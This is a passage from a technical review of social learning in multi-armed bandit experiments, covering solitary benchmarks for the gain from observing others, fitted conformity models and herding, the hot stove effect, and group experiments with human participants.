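The researcher doesn't need a model of how people learn, because the inequality holds for forgetful and superstitious players as well as careful ones. The researcher must know the task's statistics, such as how payoffs are distributed and how often they change, but in a laboratory game the researcher sets these. The limit applies only to averages, since one lucky player can beat any benchmark in a single game, so the benchmark can't be used to identify which people gained.

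### One person and 120 programs

Each person played the 100-armed restless bandit alongside the 120 simulated agents, using the tournament's three moves. In two of the game's four versions, Innovate returned one random arm, and in the other two it returned the best of ten. Players could remember three arms at a time. They had three rounds of pure learning, then played 100 rounds for points.

Each agent had a threshold between 1 and 12. If it knew an arm with a payoff above its threshold, it played that arm, and otherwise it spent the round learning. Agents also differed in how often they learned by observing, from never to 90% of the time.

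The agents played their 1,000 rounds before any person took part, and each person joined a randomly chosen stretch of 103 rounds from the recording. People could observe the agents without being observed by them. The experiment therefore measures what one person gains from an existing crowd.

The 67 participants, many of them science students at Kitasato University in Japan, each played up to four games, at most one per version. They won a 300-yen prepaid card each time they finished among the top 20 of the 121 players, and the last 46 participants also received a fixed fee. This rewarded a high rank rather than a high average, so some people may have gambled. That wouldn't invalidate the estimate, because I limits what any lone player can average, whatever their aim.

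### What each move is worth

The benchmark player chooses the move with the highest expected payoff per round over the rest of the game. Let p be the chance that an arm's payoff changes in a given round, and n the number of rounds left, including the current one. Let x be the last known payoff of an arm, seen a rounds ago. E(s) is the average payoff of a random arm (1.68 points), E(s_I) the average payoff of an arm found by Innovate, and Ō the average payoff of the arms that agents played in the previous round. The formulas are

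Exploit = E(s) + (x − E(s)) × (1 − p)^a × S(n) / n

Innovate = E(s) × (n − 1)/n + (E(s_I) − E(s)) × (1 − p) × S(n − 1) / n

Observe = E(s) × (n − 1)/n + (Ō − E(s)) × (1 − p)² × S(n − 1) / n

where S(k) = [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p.

In each formula, the arm's value is that of an average arm plus its advantage over the average, and that advantage shrinks as the arm becomes more likely to have changed. An agent that plays Innovate or Observe also gives up one round's payoff. The formula for Observe has an extra factor of (1 − p) because observed information is one round older.

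For example, take p = 0.1 with 50 rounds left, and let Innovate return the best of ten arms, so that E(s_I) is 9.63. An arm that yielded 12 in the last round is worth 3.53 per round. Observing agents whose arms average 12 is worth 3.31, and innovating is worth 3.07, so the player stays with the arm. If the arm then yields nothing, its value falls to 1.38 and the player should observe.

Comparing the last two formulas shows when observing is better than searching. The number of rounds left cancels out, and the condition is

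Ō > E(s) + (E(s_I) − E(s)) / (1 − p).

When a search returns the best of ten arms, the agents' arms must average more than about 10.5 if p is 0.1, and more than about 11.6 if p is 0.2. When a search samples only one arm, E(s_I) equals E(s), and the agents' arms only need to average more than 1.68. Agents easily exceed that average if they choose the best arm they know.

### Where people beat the benchmark

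Yoshida and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated games to find I, the average score of a player who followed the formulas but never observed. They plot I for each of the four versions but do not give the numbers.

| Case | Chance of change per round | Arms sampled per search | People's average per round (H) | Number of people | H compared with I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 8.0 ± 0.6 | 54 | above |
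| B | 10% | 10 | 11.1 ± 0.5 | 65 | below |
| C | 20% | 1 | 5.2 ± 0.3 | 54 | above |
| D | 20% | 10 | 6.7 ± 0.3 | 52 | below |

People gained from observing in cases A and C, where searching was weak. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the swarm intelligence effect appears only when observing is far better than searching.

The results for B and D do not show that people gained nothing there. They also simulated a player who could both search and observe, whose score they call I+O and treat as an upper limit on what anyone can earn. The estimated minimum gain can then be split into two parts:

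H − I = [(I+O) − I] − [(I+O) − H]

The first bracket is the value of observing to a perfect player, and the second is what people lose by playing imperfectly. In cases B and D the first bracket was small, so even a modest number of mistakes made the estimate negative. People playing alone would also have made mistakes and might have done even worse, so these estimates don't show whether people gained from observing. A researcher could find out by giving some participants the same game without the Observe button.

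The upper limit is also looser than it looks. To keep the simulation simple, the I+O player had to use Innovate in the three learning rounds, while people could observe from the start. This put the I+O player at a disadvantage in cases A and C.

A regression on the participants' own choices gives some indirect evidence. In all four cases, people who spent more of their moves on learning earned less. In case A, they earned about 1.1 fewer points per round for every ten extra learning moves per hundred. In case C, people who did more of their learning by observing earned more. The estimates for A and D were in the same direction, but chance could explain them. These correlations compare different people, so they don't measure how much any one person gained.

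### A lone player who beats the benchmark

The argument works only if no lone player can beat I, which Yoshida and colleagues' formulas don't guarantee. They value a newly found arm as if the player would stay with it until the end of the game. In the example above, an arm that paid 12 was valued at only 3.53 per round because the formula includes dozens of rounds after the arm has probably changed. A real player would leave the arm when it stopped paying. The benchmark player also leaves, since it reapplies the formulas each round, but it ignores the option to search again later when deciding whether to search.

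This makes a lone player who follows the formulas too easily satisfied. In case A, such a player accepts any arm that paid 2 or more until the last few rounds. Accepting these arms earns about 4.5 points per round in the long run. A player who keeps searching until an arm pays at least 6, and starts searching again when it drops below 6, earns about 5.5. Similarly, among the recorded agents in case A that never observed, the most successful had a threshold of about 4, so they held out for 5 or more.

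A benchmark that is too low makes the estimated minimum gain too high. *Within Epsilon of Optimal Play in the Cultaptation Social Learning Game*, by Carr, Raboin and colleagues, analyses the same problem in the tournament's game, where the best move in the short run may not be the best in the long run.

### A ceiling for the same game

A lone player's average payoff in case A can't exceed the best possible average in an easier version of the game, and that limit can be calculated. In the easier version, a search also earns whatever the new arm pays, and an arm that the player leaves keeps its payoff until the player returns. A neglected bad arm can no longer improve, but this doesn't hurt the player because a fresh arm is always available and at least as good.

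Call that best average v. A fresh arm pays E(s) on its first play. If it pays more than v, the player stays until it changes, which takes (1 − p)/p more rounds on average, and each of these rounds earns s − v more than usual. If it pays less, the player moves on. A fresh arm is just worth playing when

v = E(s) + [(1 − p)/p] × (average of s − v, counting arms below v as zero).

The solution for case A is 6.4, and the three free learning rounds raise the highest possible average over 100 rounds to about 6.5. In case C, it is about 4.5. In cases B and D, where a search returns the best of ten arms, a similar calculation gives 16.1 and 11.3, respectively.

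The next table compares these ceilings with two simple rules for a lone player. The figures for the rules are long-run averages for a player who remembers only the arm in play.

| Case | Accept what the formulas accept | Hold out for a better arm | Ceiling for any lone player | People who could observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 (2 or more) | 5.5 (6 or more) | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| B | 13.4 (10 or more) | 14.9 (17 or more) | 16.1 | 11.1 |
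| C | 3.3 (2 or more) | 3.5 (4 or more) | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| D | 9.9 (10 or more) | 10.1 (12 or more) | 11.3 | 6.7 |

The conclusions for cases A and C still hold, but the minimum gain is smaller. In case A, it is about 3.5 points per round if the lone player accepts what the formulas accept, but 1.5 if the researcher uses the ceiling as the benchmark. In case C, the same change reduces it from about 1.9 to 0.7. The true solitary optimum lies somewhere between the patient rule and the ceiling, so the largest minimum gain the data can support is between 1.5 and 2.5 in case A, and between 0.7 and 1.7 in case C.

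### Adding a confidence limit

H is an average over a sample of people, so H − I can be positive by luck. To allow for this, the researcher can replace H with the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data.

Suppose 40 people each play three games in which they can watch others. Their individual averages across the three games have a mean of 10.4 points per round and a standard deviation of 3.0. No one playing alone can average more than 9.2.

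1. The standard error of the mean is 3.0 / √40 = 0.47.
2. The one-sided 95% lower limit for H is 10.4 − 1.68 × 0.47 = 9.6.
3. Subtracting the ceiling gives 9.6 − 9.2 = 0.4.

The researcher can report that the average gain was at least 0.4 points per round, with 95% confidence, and that the best estimate of this minimum is 1.2. The data give no useful upper limit on the gain. If H had been 8.7, the minimum would have been −0.5, and the researcher should have reported that the comparison was uninformative.

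Averaging each person's games first matters because a skilled player does well in all three. If the researcher treated the 120 games as 120 separate people, and their scores had a standard deviation of 3.6, the standard error would shrink to 0.33 and the reported minimum gain would rise to almost 0.7, even though the data were the same. A ceiling estimated by simulation also has a standard error, but enough simulated games make it negligible.

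Repeated play was less of a problem for Yoshida and colleagues because nobody played the same version twice, so each H is an average over different people. Practice from earlier games could have raised some scores, but a ceiling for players who already know the game's statistics allows for that. The four results aren't independent, though, because largely the same people produced them all.

Yoshida and colleagues don't say what their ± figures mean. If they are standard errors, the same method, with ceilings of 6.5 in case A and 4.5 in case C, gives 95% lower limits on the gain of about 0.5 and 0.2 points per round.

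These limits are probably too optimistic because players shared recordings. Everyone who played the same version faced a 103-round stretch of the same 1,000-round recording, which has room for only nine such stretches without overlap. If the recording happened to contain unusually good arms, many players would have benefited from the same luck. In the worst case, where all the variation between players came from their stretch of the recording, the standard error in case A would be about 1.4 instead of 0.6, and the minimum gain of 1.5 would no longer be clearly above zero. The researchers could have reduced this problem by running the lone player on the same stretch that each participant faced and averaging the differences.

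People probably gained from observing others in cases A and C, since both comparisons suggest a gain even against a strict ceiling on solitary performance. How much they gained is much less certain.

### Exact values for a lone player

In simpler games, a researcher can calculate the solitary optimum exactly. Nakayama and colleagues tested groups of three people in a game with one good arm, using the rules of their equilibrium model. Searching for the good arm succeeded 10% of the time, and copying succeeded 80% of the time if another player knew the arm. Lone players can only search when they don't know the good arm, and under these rules they would know it 32% of the time in the long run. The 33 participants knew it 40%, 42% and 37% of the time in three half-hour rounds, so their minimum gains were 8, 10 and 5 percentage points.

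The participants also did better than the model's best possible group, which would know the good arm 36% of the time. That figure is for players who each copy at a fixed rate. Real players can do better by searching just after the good arm has changed, when nobody has anything to copy, and copying later. This would explain the result without affecting the lone player's 32%. But if people did better because the game they played differed from the model, the 32% could also be too low.

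For many ordinary bandits, the exact solution is the *Gittins index*, which John Gittins introduced in the 1970s. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, explains that the method compares each uncertain arm with an arm of known, fixed payoff. The uncertain arm's index is the fixed payoff at which a player would be indifferent between the two, and the best policy is to always play the arm with the highest index. The v in the calculation above is a fixed payoff of this kind.

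The method is exact if the arms are independent, each arm changes only when someone plays it, the player values each round at a constant fraction of the one before, and the game has no final round. A laboratory game with a set number of rounds does not meet the last condition. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that Gittins's result fails for such games, and that an earlier paper had wrongly claimed otherwise. An experimenter can get around this by giving each round the same chance of being the last. If that chance is 2%, the expected total is the same as in an endless game where each round counts for 98% of the one before.

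For games with a fixed length, the researcher can use *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last round. Suppose that two machines pay one coin or nothing, that the experimenter has drawn each machine's rate at random between 0 and 1, and that the player has two pulls. After a win, the machine's expected rate is 2/3, so the player should stay. After a loss, it is 1/3, so the player should switch to the other machine, whose expected rate is 1/2. The first pull wins half the time, so the best possible average is

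1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 1.08 coins.

If people who could watch others averaged 1.25 coins over many such games, they gained at least 0.17.

The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of arms. With the game cut off at 100 rounds, a formula in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) gives about 3.8 million calculations for two arms and 1.1 billion for three. With 30 arms, as in Toyokawa and colleagues' experiment, the number would be more than 10^27, even if each arm paid only one coin or nothing. For two arms, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) shows that computers can exactly solve much longer games than researchers commonly believe.

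Both methods give the best average over arms drawn from a known distribution, but a player can exceed that average on one particular set of arms. If every participant faces the same three machines, with the best one on the right, a person who habitually starts on the right can beat the calculated optimum without watching anyone. The experimenter therefore has to draw new arms for each game from the distribution used in the calculation.

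### Ceilings when the optimum is out of reach

The exact solitary optimum of a restless bandit is usually impractical to compute. *LP-based policies for restless bandits* (2021) relaxes the rule that the player must play a set number of arms in every round, and requires the player to play that number only on average. The relaxed player can still do everything the real player can, so its best score is at least as high. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve because it is a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem with straight-line constraints. *Restless Bandits with Many Arms* (2021) uses the same relaxation and shows that the size of the program doesn't grow with the number of arms.

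Another approach is to let the simulated player see the future but subtract a penalty from its score for using what it sees. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (2019) applies this to bandits with a fixed number of rounds. If the penalties average zero or less for a player that can't see the future, the best score after penalties is a valid upper limit on what such a player can achieve. Stricter penalties bring this limit closer to the true optimum but require more computation.

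A researcher might not need a relaxation for the tournament's own game. *When Innovation Matters*, also by Carr, Raboin and colleagues, gives a formula for when a player in a simplified version should stop innovating and start exploiting. If the near-optimal algorithms in *Theoretical and Experimental Analysis of an Evolutionary Social-Learning Game* (2012) can be restricted to Innovate and Exploit, and the resulting strategy's score is provably within a known distance of the best possible under that restriction, then no lone player can be expected to score more than the strategy's score plus that distance.

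## Fitted learning models and the causes of herding

A solitary benchmark puts a minimum on the gain from watching others, but it doesn't explain why a group gains in one game and loses in the next. To explain the difference, researchers write a rule for how a person might combine their own results with other people's choices, then look for the settings that best match what each participant did. Most studies of group bandits use a version of the rule that Xi and Toyokawa gave their simulated agents.

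### From payoffs and neighbours to a choice

The player keeps an estimate of what each option pays. After each choice, the estimate for the chosen option moves part of the way towards the payoff:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

The *learning rate* α lies between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 10 and the option yields a reward of 20, the new estimate is 13 with a learning rate of 0.3 and 19 with 0.9. The estimates for all other options stay the same, no matter how long ago the player last tried them.

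A formula called *softmax* turns the estimates into choice probabilities. For two options, it is

personal probability of A = e^(β × estimate of A) / [e^(β × estimate of A) + e^(β × estimate of B)]

The *inverse temperature* β sets how strictly the player follows the estimates, so a lower β means more exploration. If A's estimate is 15 and B's is 20, a player with a β of 0.18 picks B 71% of the time, and one with a β of 1 picks it 99% of the time.

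The next step counts what the others chose in the previous round and raises each count to a power θ, the *conformity exponent*:

social pull of A = (number choosing A)^θ / [(number choosing A)^θ + (number choosing B)^θ]

Suppose six of ten others chose A and four chose B. With an exponent of 1, A's social pull is 0.60, the same as its share. With an exponent of 3, it is 216 / (216 + 64) = 0.77, so an exponent above 1 produces conformity. An exponent of 0 gives 0.50 whatever the others do, and a negative exponent gives the less popular option the stronger pull.

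Finally, the *copying weight* σ mixes the two:

probability of A = (1 − σ) × personal probability + σ × social pull

If the player's own experience gives A a probability of 0.5 and the copying weight is 0.3, the player chooses A with probability 0.53 when the exponent is 1 and 0.58 when it is 3. (The published formula also adds 0.1 to each count, which hardly changes these figures.) With a copying weight of 0.9, these probabilities are 0.59 and 0.74. A high exponent therefore has little effect on a player who gives copying little weight.

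A researcher can see choices and payoffs but not α, β, σ or θ. For any candidate settings, the model gives the probability of each choice a participant made, and fitting finds the settings that make the actual choices likely. The studies below estimate all participants' settings together and assume that these settings vary around a common average, so the estimate for someone whose choices provide little information stays close to that average.

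### How a group gets stuck

*A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making* (Tump, Deffner and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with five simulated players choosing between two options. One option averaged 20 points and the other 15, until the second became the better one halfway through the game. Without copying, only some players learned which option was best. With a copying weight of 0.3 and an exponent of 1.5, all five found the better option and followed the change. With a weight of 0.7 and an exponent of 5, they settled quickly on the better option and stayed there after it became the worse one.

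Suppose all five players are on the old option and one comes to believe in the new one, with a personal probability of 90%. Under the formula, this player chooses the new option 63% of the time at a copying weight of 0.3, but only 27% at 0.7. When they do, each of the others sees one person on the new option and three on the old. The new option's social pull is then 16% with an exponent of 1.5, but 0.4% with an exponent of 5, so the first person to leave attracts almost nobody. The others can't easily discover the change themselves either, because they learn about an option only when they choose it.

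Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland (2019) simulated groups of 3, 10 and 30 under many settings in *Social learning strategies regulate the wisdom and madness of interactive crowds*. With an exponent of 1, groups of every size recovered quickly from a change in payoffs, even at a copying weight of 0.9. With an exponent of 3 and the same copying weight, groups converged almost at random on a good or a poor option and then stayed with it.

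Small groups suffered less because a majority of three is only two people, who may explore in the same round by chance. If each member independently tries something new in 10% of rounds, at least two of three will do so together about once in 36 rounds, compared with about once in 6,800 for at least six of ten.

Which settings trap a group also depends on the task. In simulations in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026), the copying weight that worked best at low noise made agents almost completely insensitive to change when noise was higher. A group that tracks its environment well can therefore almost stop responding to changes when noise increases, even if its members keep learning in the same way.

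Insects can get stuck in a similar way when they follow chemical trails, because a trail remains after the insect that laid it has left. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) simulated a swarm on a three-armed bandit and cut the value of the swarm's chosen spot to zero. The swarm regrouped at the new best spot in only 13% of runs, because the agents kept reinforcing the old trail. Adding some agents that explored helped swarms leave the old spot.

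### A slot machine that improved at round 41

Toyokawa, Whalen and Laland then recruited 755 people in the United States to play the game, using an online marketplace for small jobs. They fitted the model to the 699 who played at least 30 rounds, 573 of them in groups and 126 alone. The game had 70 rounds, and in each round players chose one of three slot machines. Group members could see how many others had chosen each machine in the previous round but not what they had earned.

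For 40 rounds, one machine was good and two were poor. At round 41, one of the poor machines became better than the good one, without any announcement. The original good machine kept paying as before, so players who stayed with it saw no sign of the change. The researchers varied the difficulty by setting the gap between the machines' average payoffs at 1.26 cents for low uncertainty, 0.74 for moderate uncertainty and 0.30 for high uncertainty, where the payoffs of different machines overlapped a great deal.

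Groups clearly beat solitary players only at moderate uncertainty, where they chose the best machine more often in rounds 9 to 40 and again in the last four rounds. In rounds 42 to 45, just after the change, they did worse than solitary players. Groups had no overall advantage at low or high uncertainty. Perhaps players had little to learn from others when the task was easy, and others' choices carried little information when it was hard, but the experiment did not test this.

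After the change, the effect of group size depended on the level of uncertainty. Larger groups found the improved machine more readily than smaller ones at low uncertainty, but were more likely to stay with the outdated one at moderate uncertainty. At high uncertainty, larger groups did slightly worse, though the difference was too small to see in a graph.

The fitted parameters suggest an explanation. The average conformity exponent was 1.65 at low uncertainty, 3.00 at moderate and 2.67 at high. If ten neighbours split six to four, these exponents give the majority's option 66%, 77% and 75% of the social influence. The copying weight averaged about 0.3, fell during the game and was higher in larger groups. Large groups at moderate uncertainty therefore combined more copying with a stronger response to the majority, the combination that traps simulated groups.

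Toyokawa and colleagues checked whether these settings could produce the observed pattern by building artificial groups from the fitted participants and running each kind 10,000 times. After the change, large groups did better than small ones in 59.5% of runs at low uncertainty. At moderate uncertainty, small groups did better in 69.5% of runs. At high uncertainty, large groups did better in 50.8% of runs, about as often as small ones.

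The model classed about 80% of participants as following the majority when uncertainty was low or moderate, but only 65% when it was high. At high uncertainty, more than a quarter appeared to ignore the counts and choose at random whenever they gave weight to others, and 8% avoided popular machines. Toyokawa and colleagues suggest that this variety of strategies protected groups from herding but also made them less accurate.

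### How firm is the effect of group size?

The researchers randomly assigned the level of uncertainty but not group size. People entered an online waiting room, and the game started with whoever had arrived. Later sessions tended to have smaller groups because newer jobs had pushed the advertisement down the list and fewer people joined. If early and late participants differed in attention or experience, that could explain part of the apparent effect of group size.

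There were also few large groups. At low uncertainty, 43 people were in large groups of 12 to 16 members, which makes about three groups. At moderate uncertainty, 52 people were in large groups. The regression that compared group sizes allowed for differences between individuals but apparently not for members' influence on one another's scores. Its margins of error are therefore probably too narrow, and the reversal between low and moderate uncertainty may depend on a handful of groups.

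The difference between the exponents is uncertain too. Their 95% intervals overlap widely, at 0.83 to 2.82 under low uncertainty and 1.57 to 4.85 under moderate uncertainty. The low-uncertainty interval includes 1, the value that would mean copying without conformity.

### Paying people to agree

A fitted exponent describes how people behaved, but an experimenter has to change conformity to find out whether it causes groups to get stuck. In *Conformity and Group Performance*, Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023) did this with 240 students.

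Groups of three students, each at a separate computer, voted on two buttons for 100 rounds, and the majority's choice determined the payoff for all three. One button gave 7 points 90% of the time and the other 70% of the time, and students lost 5 points otherwise. From round 61, the better button gave 7 points only half the time. After each round, students saw their own payoff and what the other button would have given. In a randomly chosen half of the groups, students also gained one point for voting with the majority and lost two for being outvoted. Two other sets of students played alone, one of them with a list of all past payoffs on the screen.

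| Condition | Best button chosen, rounds 1–60 | Best button chosen, rounds 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 62.7% | 54.3% |
| Alone, with past payoffs listed | 70.1% | 59.8% |
| Groups without the bonus | 69.4% | 53.5% |
| Groups with the bonus | 79.2% | 37.2% |

Groups with the bonus did better than the other groups before the change, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their performance then fell more than that of the other groups, and this difference was significant. Groups without the bonus handled the change about as well as people playing alone, so being in a group did not by itself make people inflexible. An earlier study had suggested that groups adapt slowly because they remember more, but students who could see every past payoff adapted well.

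Just after the change, students in their group's minority were right more than 60% of the time, because the majority was still relying on what it had learned before the change. Students without the bonus paid less attention to being outvoted at that point. Those with the bonus were, if anything, more likely than before the change to switch their vote after being outvoted.

The random assignment makes this the best evidence here that pressure to agree slows a group's response to change. But the pressure was financial. Even a student who knew that the other button was now better had good reason to vote with the majority, because they could not change the group's choice alone and dissenting left them three points worse off than agreeing. People who copy because they think the others know something don't have this incentive, and might give up on an outdated majority sooner.

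### Why lone learners grow too cautious

In the experiments described so far, the majority became wrong because the payoffs changed. Individual learning can also make a majority wrong when payoffs are stable, through the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed this effect as another explanation for caution that people usually attribute to character or culture. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, argues that the bias arises because learners tend to correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low.

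Suppose a safe option always pays 1, and a risky one pays 1.5 on average with a standard deviation of 1. A player with a learning rate of 0.8 and an inverse temperature of 3 has a correct estimate of 1.5 for the risky option. An unusually good payoff of 3.5 raises the estimate to 3.1. The player is almost certain to choose the risky option again, and an ordinary payoff brings the estimate back down. An equally unusual bad payoff of −0.5 lowers the estimate to −0.1. The player then picks the risky option less than 4% of the time, so the low estimate lasts about 28 rounds on average.

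Denrell worked out how often such a player chooses the risky option in the long run:

share of risky choices = 1 / [1 + e^(β²V/2 − βd)], where V = α × s² / (2 − α)

Here d is the amount by which the risky option's average exceeds the safe payoff, s is the standard deviation of the risky payoffs, and V measures how much the player's estimate would bounce around if the player always chose the risky option. With the payoffs above, the player chooses the worse, safe option most of the time if

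α × (β + 1) > 2.

At an inverse temperature of 3, learners choose the risky option 73% of the time with a learning rate of 0.2, 50% with a rate of 0.5 and 18% with a rate of 0.8. The threshold of 2 is specific to this pair of options and would be lower if the risky option's average payoff were closer to the safe payoff or if the risky payoffs varied more.

### How a minority can help a cautious majority

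In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) found in simulations that weak conformity to the majority often helps a group even when most of its members have become too cautious.

A player who has been disappointed by the risky option might choose it only 5% of the time without copying. Suppose that, of ten others, eight choose the safe option and two the risky one. With a copying weight of 0.3 and an exponent of 1, the player chooses the risky option with probability 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 9.5%. Copying nearly doubles the player's chance of trying the risky option again, even though most of the group plays safe, because the group favors the safe option less strongly than the player does. With an exponent of 4, the two players on the risky option have little influence, and the probability falls to 3.6%. For this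 player and this split, copying raises the chance of choosing the risky option only if the exponent is below about 2.1.

A second process can then take over. Players who return to the risky option discover that it usually pays well, and some of them stay. This leaves fewer people on the safe option, which weakens its social influence, so more players return. Once most players choose the risky option, conformity favours it. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier call the whole sequence "collective behavioural rescue".

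A simpler model isolates this mechanism by ignoring the details of learning. People in it have either a good or a bad opinion of the risky option. For example, they might move to the option they prefer with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.2. Without copying, these probabilities mean that most people end up on the safe option unless at least 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 78% of risky choices turn out well. With an exponent of 2 and a moderate copying weight, most end up on the risky option when only 70% of risky choices turn out well, even if everyone starts on the safe one. With heavier copying, the group can settle on either option depending on where it starts, as in an information cascade.

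Part of the improvement comes from making people less consistent. An exponent of 0, which adds random choices, also sent some disappointed players back to the risky option. But copying in proportion to the others' choices moved more of the group there than random choices did.

In simulated groups of five whose members had different learning rates, copying most helped those most prone to the hot stove effect. Members who would have done well alone lost a little, and they lost more when three of the five were prone to the effect. The group's average was lower when members differed in how much weight they gave to copying, because those who copied very little missed the benefit and those who copied heavily hardly used their own experience.

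### Four gambles played alone and in groups

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier tested the idea online with 185 people who played alone and 400 who played in groups of two to eight. Each person played one of four games and made 70 choices. Group members saw how many people had picked each option in the previous round.

| Game | Best risky option (average) | Best safe option | Other options (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
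| One risky, one safe | 550 points with probability 0.3, otherwise 50 (200) | 150 | none |
| One risky, three safe | 425 with probability 0.4, otherwise 50 (200) | 150 | safe: 125 and 100 |
| Two risky, two safe | 425 with probability 0.4, otherwise 50 (200) | 150 | safe: 125; risky: 125 |
| Risk does not pay | 220 with probability 0.3, otherwise 50 (101) | 150 | none |

In the first three games, the risky option disappoints most of the time but pays more in the long run. The researchers made the payoffs lopsided because a pilot study had suggested that people were not very prone to the hot stove effect. They added the fourth game a year later at the request of the paper's reviewers.

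The results only partly matched the prediction. In the first three games, people whose fitted settings made them more prone to the hot stove effect chose the risky option less often in the second half of the game. Group members with a higher copying weight chose it more often. The simulations had shown that the majority could shift from the safe option to the risky one, but such a large shift was not widespread.

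The fitted parameters may explain this. The average copying weight was only 0.08 to 0.12 across the four games, and the average exponent was 1.4 to 1.8. The median value of α × (β + 1) was 0.3 for people alone and 0.5 for group members, so most participants probably had little excess caution for copying to correct.

The effect of copying on a typical person was also small. In the first game, the regression implies that raising someone's copying weight from 0.08 to 0.18 would increase how often they choose the risky option from 50% to about 53%. The regression has a separate term for belonging to a group, and its estimate was close to zero and highly uncertain in the first three games. Because the regression lets the effect of being in a group vary with people's settings, this term isn't an estimate of the average gain.

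In the fourth game, where the safe option was better, a higher copying weight was also associated with more risky choices, and its effect on the odds of a risky choice was the largest of the four games. Few people chose the risky option in that game, so a large change in the odds can mean they chose it only slightly more often. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier argue that this harm would seldom matter in nature, because riskier options often have higher average returns. Still, copying seems to have drawn people towards the risky option whether or not it was the better one.

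They expect a stronger rescue in restless bandits, where earlier studies had found learning rates above 0.5. But an older study by Biele, Erev and Ert, *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that the typical participant in such games did not learn to avoid risk at all. If people playing alone aren't too cautious, there is no excess caution for the group to correct.

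### Can the fitted settings be trusted?

With a fitted model, a researcher can simulate what the same people would have done in a larger group or with weaker conformity, which can't be observed in the raw choices. The model can also separate causes that produce the same outcome. Some low-uncertainty groups in the slot-machine experiment seem to have herded although their conformity was fairly weak. Toyokawa and colleagues suspect that these players got stuck because each relied heavily on past experience and explored little. Such a group looks the same as a group of conformists in the final rounds, but the fitted model can distinguish them because it also uses the earlier rounds, where their choices differ.

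*The illusion of conformity* makes a similar point about animals. Simulated animals that learned only by trial and error, balancing competition against the risk of predators, produced patterns that resembled conformity without copying anyone.

Researchers check the estimates with a *parameter recovery* test. They simulate players with known settings, fit the model to the simulated choices and compare the estimated settings with the known ones. In the slot-machine study, at least 93% of the true individual values fell within the estimated ranges. Sorting players into types worked less well. Of 572 simulated players, the procedure wrongly classed 106 as choosing at random and 37 as following or avoiding the majority. It could not reliably detect weak copying, with an exponent between 0 and 1, so some of the real participants classed as random choosers were probably weak copiers.

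In the study of the four gambles, each estimated setting had a correlation of more than 0.5 with its true value, but a correlation of 0.5 would still leave three-quarters of the variation between people unexplained. The study's regressions use these estimates to predict risky choices in the second half of the game. The estimates come partly from those same choices, so the copying weight is not a fully independent predictor of risk-taking.

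A recovery test also assumes that people follow the model, and there are rival models. In the model described here, which researchers call *decision biasing*, other people's choices affect what a player does next but not what the player believes about the options. Under *value shaping*, seeing others choose an option raises the player's own estimate of it, as if the option had paid a small bonus. The social influence in decision biasing ends as soon as others stop choosing the option, whereas the inflated estimate in value shaping remains until the player's own results correct it. A group of value shapers might therefore keep choosing an outdated option for longer.

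The evidence on which model is right is mixed. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, fitted four models to the choices of people who watched a demonstrator, and value shaping fitted best. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier compared value shaping with decision biasing on their own data and found that decision biasing fitted better. Their participants reacted to each other in groups, which may explain the difference. Schultner and colleagues found that their own model, in which people adjust their copying to the rewards it brings, fitted better than either. If that is right, a single exponent for each person averages over habits that changed during the game.

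At low uncertainty, the real groups of 12 and 16, and one group of nine, found the improved machine more successfully than 95% of the groups simulated with the fitted model. These include most of the large groups that did so well after the change, so the model explains only part of their success. Toyokawa and colleagues suggest that people may copy options whose popularity is rising fast. If three members of a group of twelve move to a machine that nobody was using, people who follow that rule would join them. The fitted model, with its exponent of 1.65, would instead give about 86% of the social influence to the nine who stayed.

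## Experiments with differing rewards, search costs and group incentives

In most games used to fit learning models, each option has the same payoffs for every player, and players see a count of everyone's choices before each round. Outside the laboratory, one person's favourite restaurant may not suit someone else, looking around takes time, and people often share what they earn. Several newer experiments include these complications.

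### Similar tastes, different best options

In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward* (Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues, 2024), each member of a group of four had a separate grid of 121 tiles and 14 clicks per round to earn as much as possible. Neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards, so a good tile was likely to have others nearby. The four grids were variations on a single pattern, with a correlation of about 0.6 between any two. High rewards were therefore in roughly the same region for everyone, but each player's best tile was in a different place. Players saw all of their teammates' clicks and rewards, and their clicks did not reduce the rewards available to others.

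The researchers compared four models of how people might play this game. In the asocial model, players learn only from their own clicks. They also use each result to update their estimates for nearby tiles, and they add a bonus for tiles they are unsure about, as in the UCB rule. In the decision biasing model, players lean towards tiles that teammates clicked. In the third model, a version of value shaping, players move their estimate of a teammate's tile part of the way towards the payoff the teammate received, but leave their estimates for the surrounding tiles unchanged. In the fourth, *social generalization*, players treat a teammate's result like one of their own but as noisier evidence, so they also update their estimates for the tiles around it.

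For a single result on a tile the player knows nothing about, the last model comes down to

change in estimate = (payoff − expected payoff) / (1 + noise).

Suppose a tile yields 10 points more than expected. If the player clicked it, their estimate for that tile rises by nearly 10 because the noise is almost zero. If a teammate clicked it and the player assigns a noise of 3.2 to teammates' results, the estimate rises by 2.4, and the estimate for the next tile rises by 2.1. These adjustments are small, but a player sees 42 of the teammates' clicks in a round and makes only 14.

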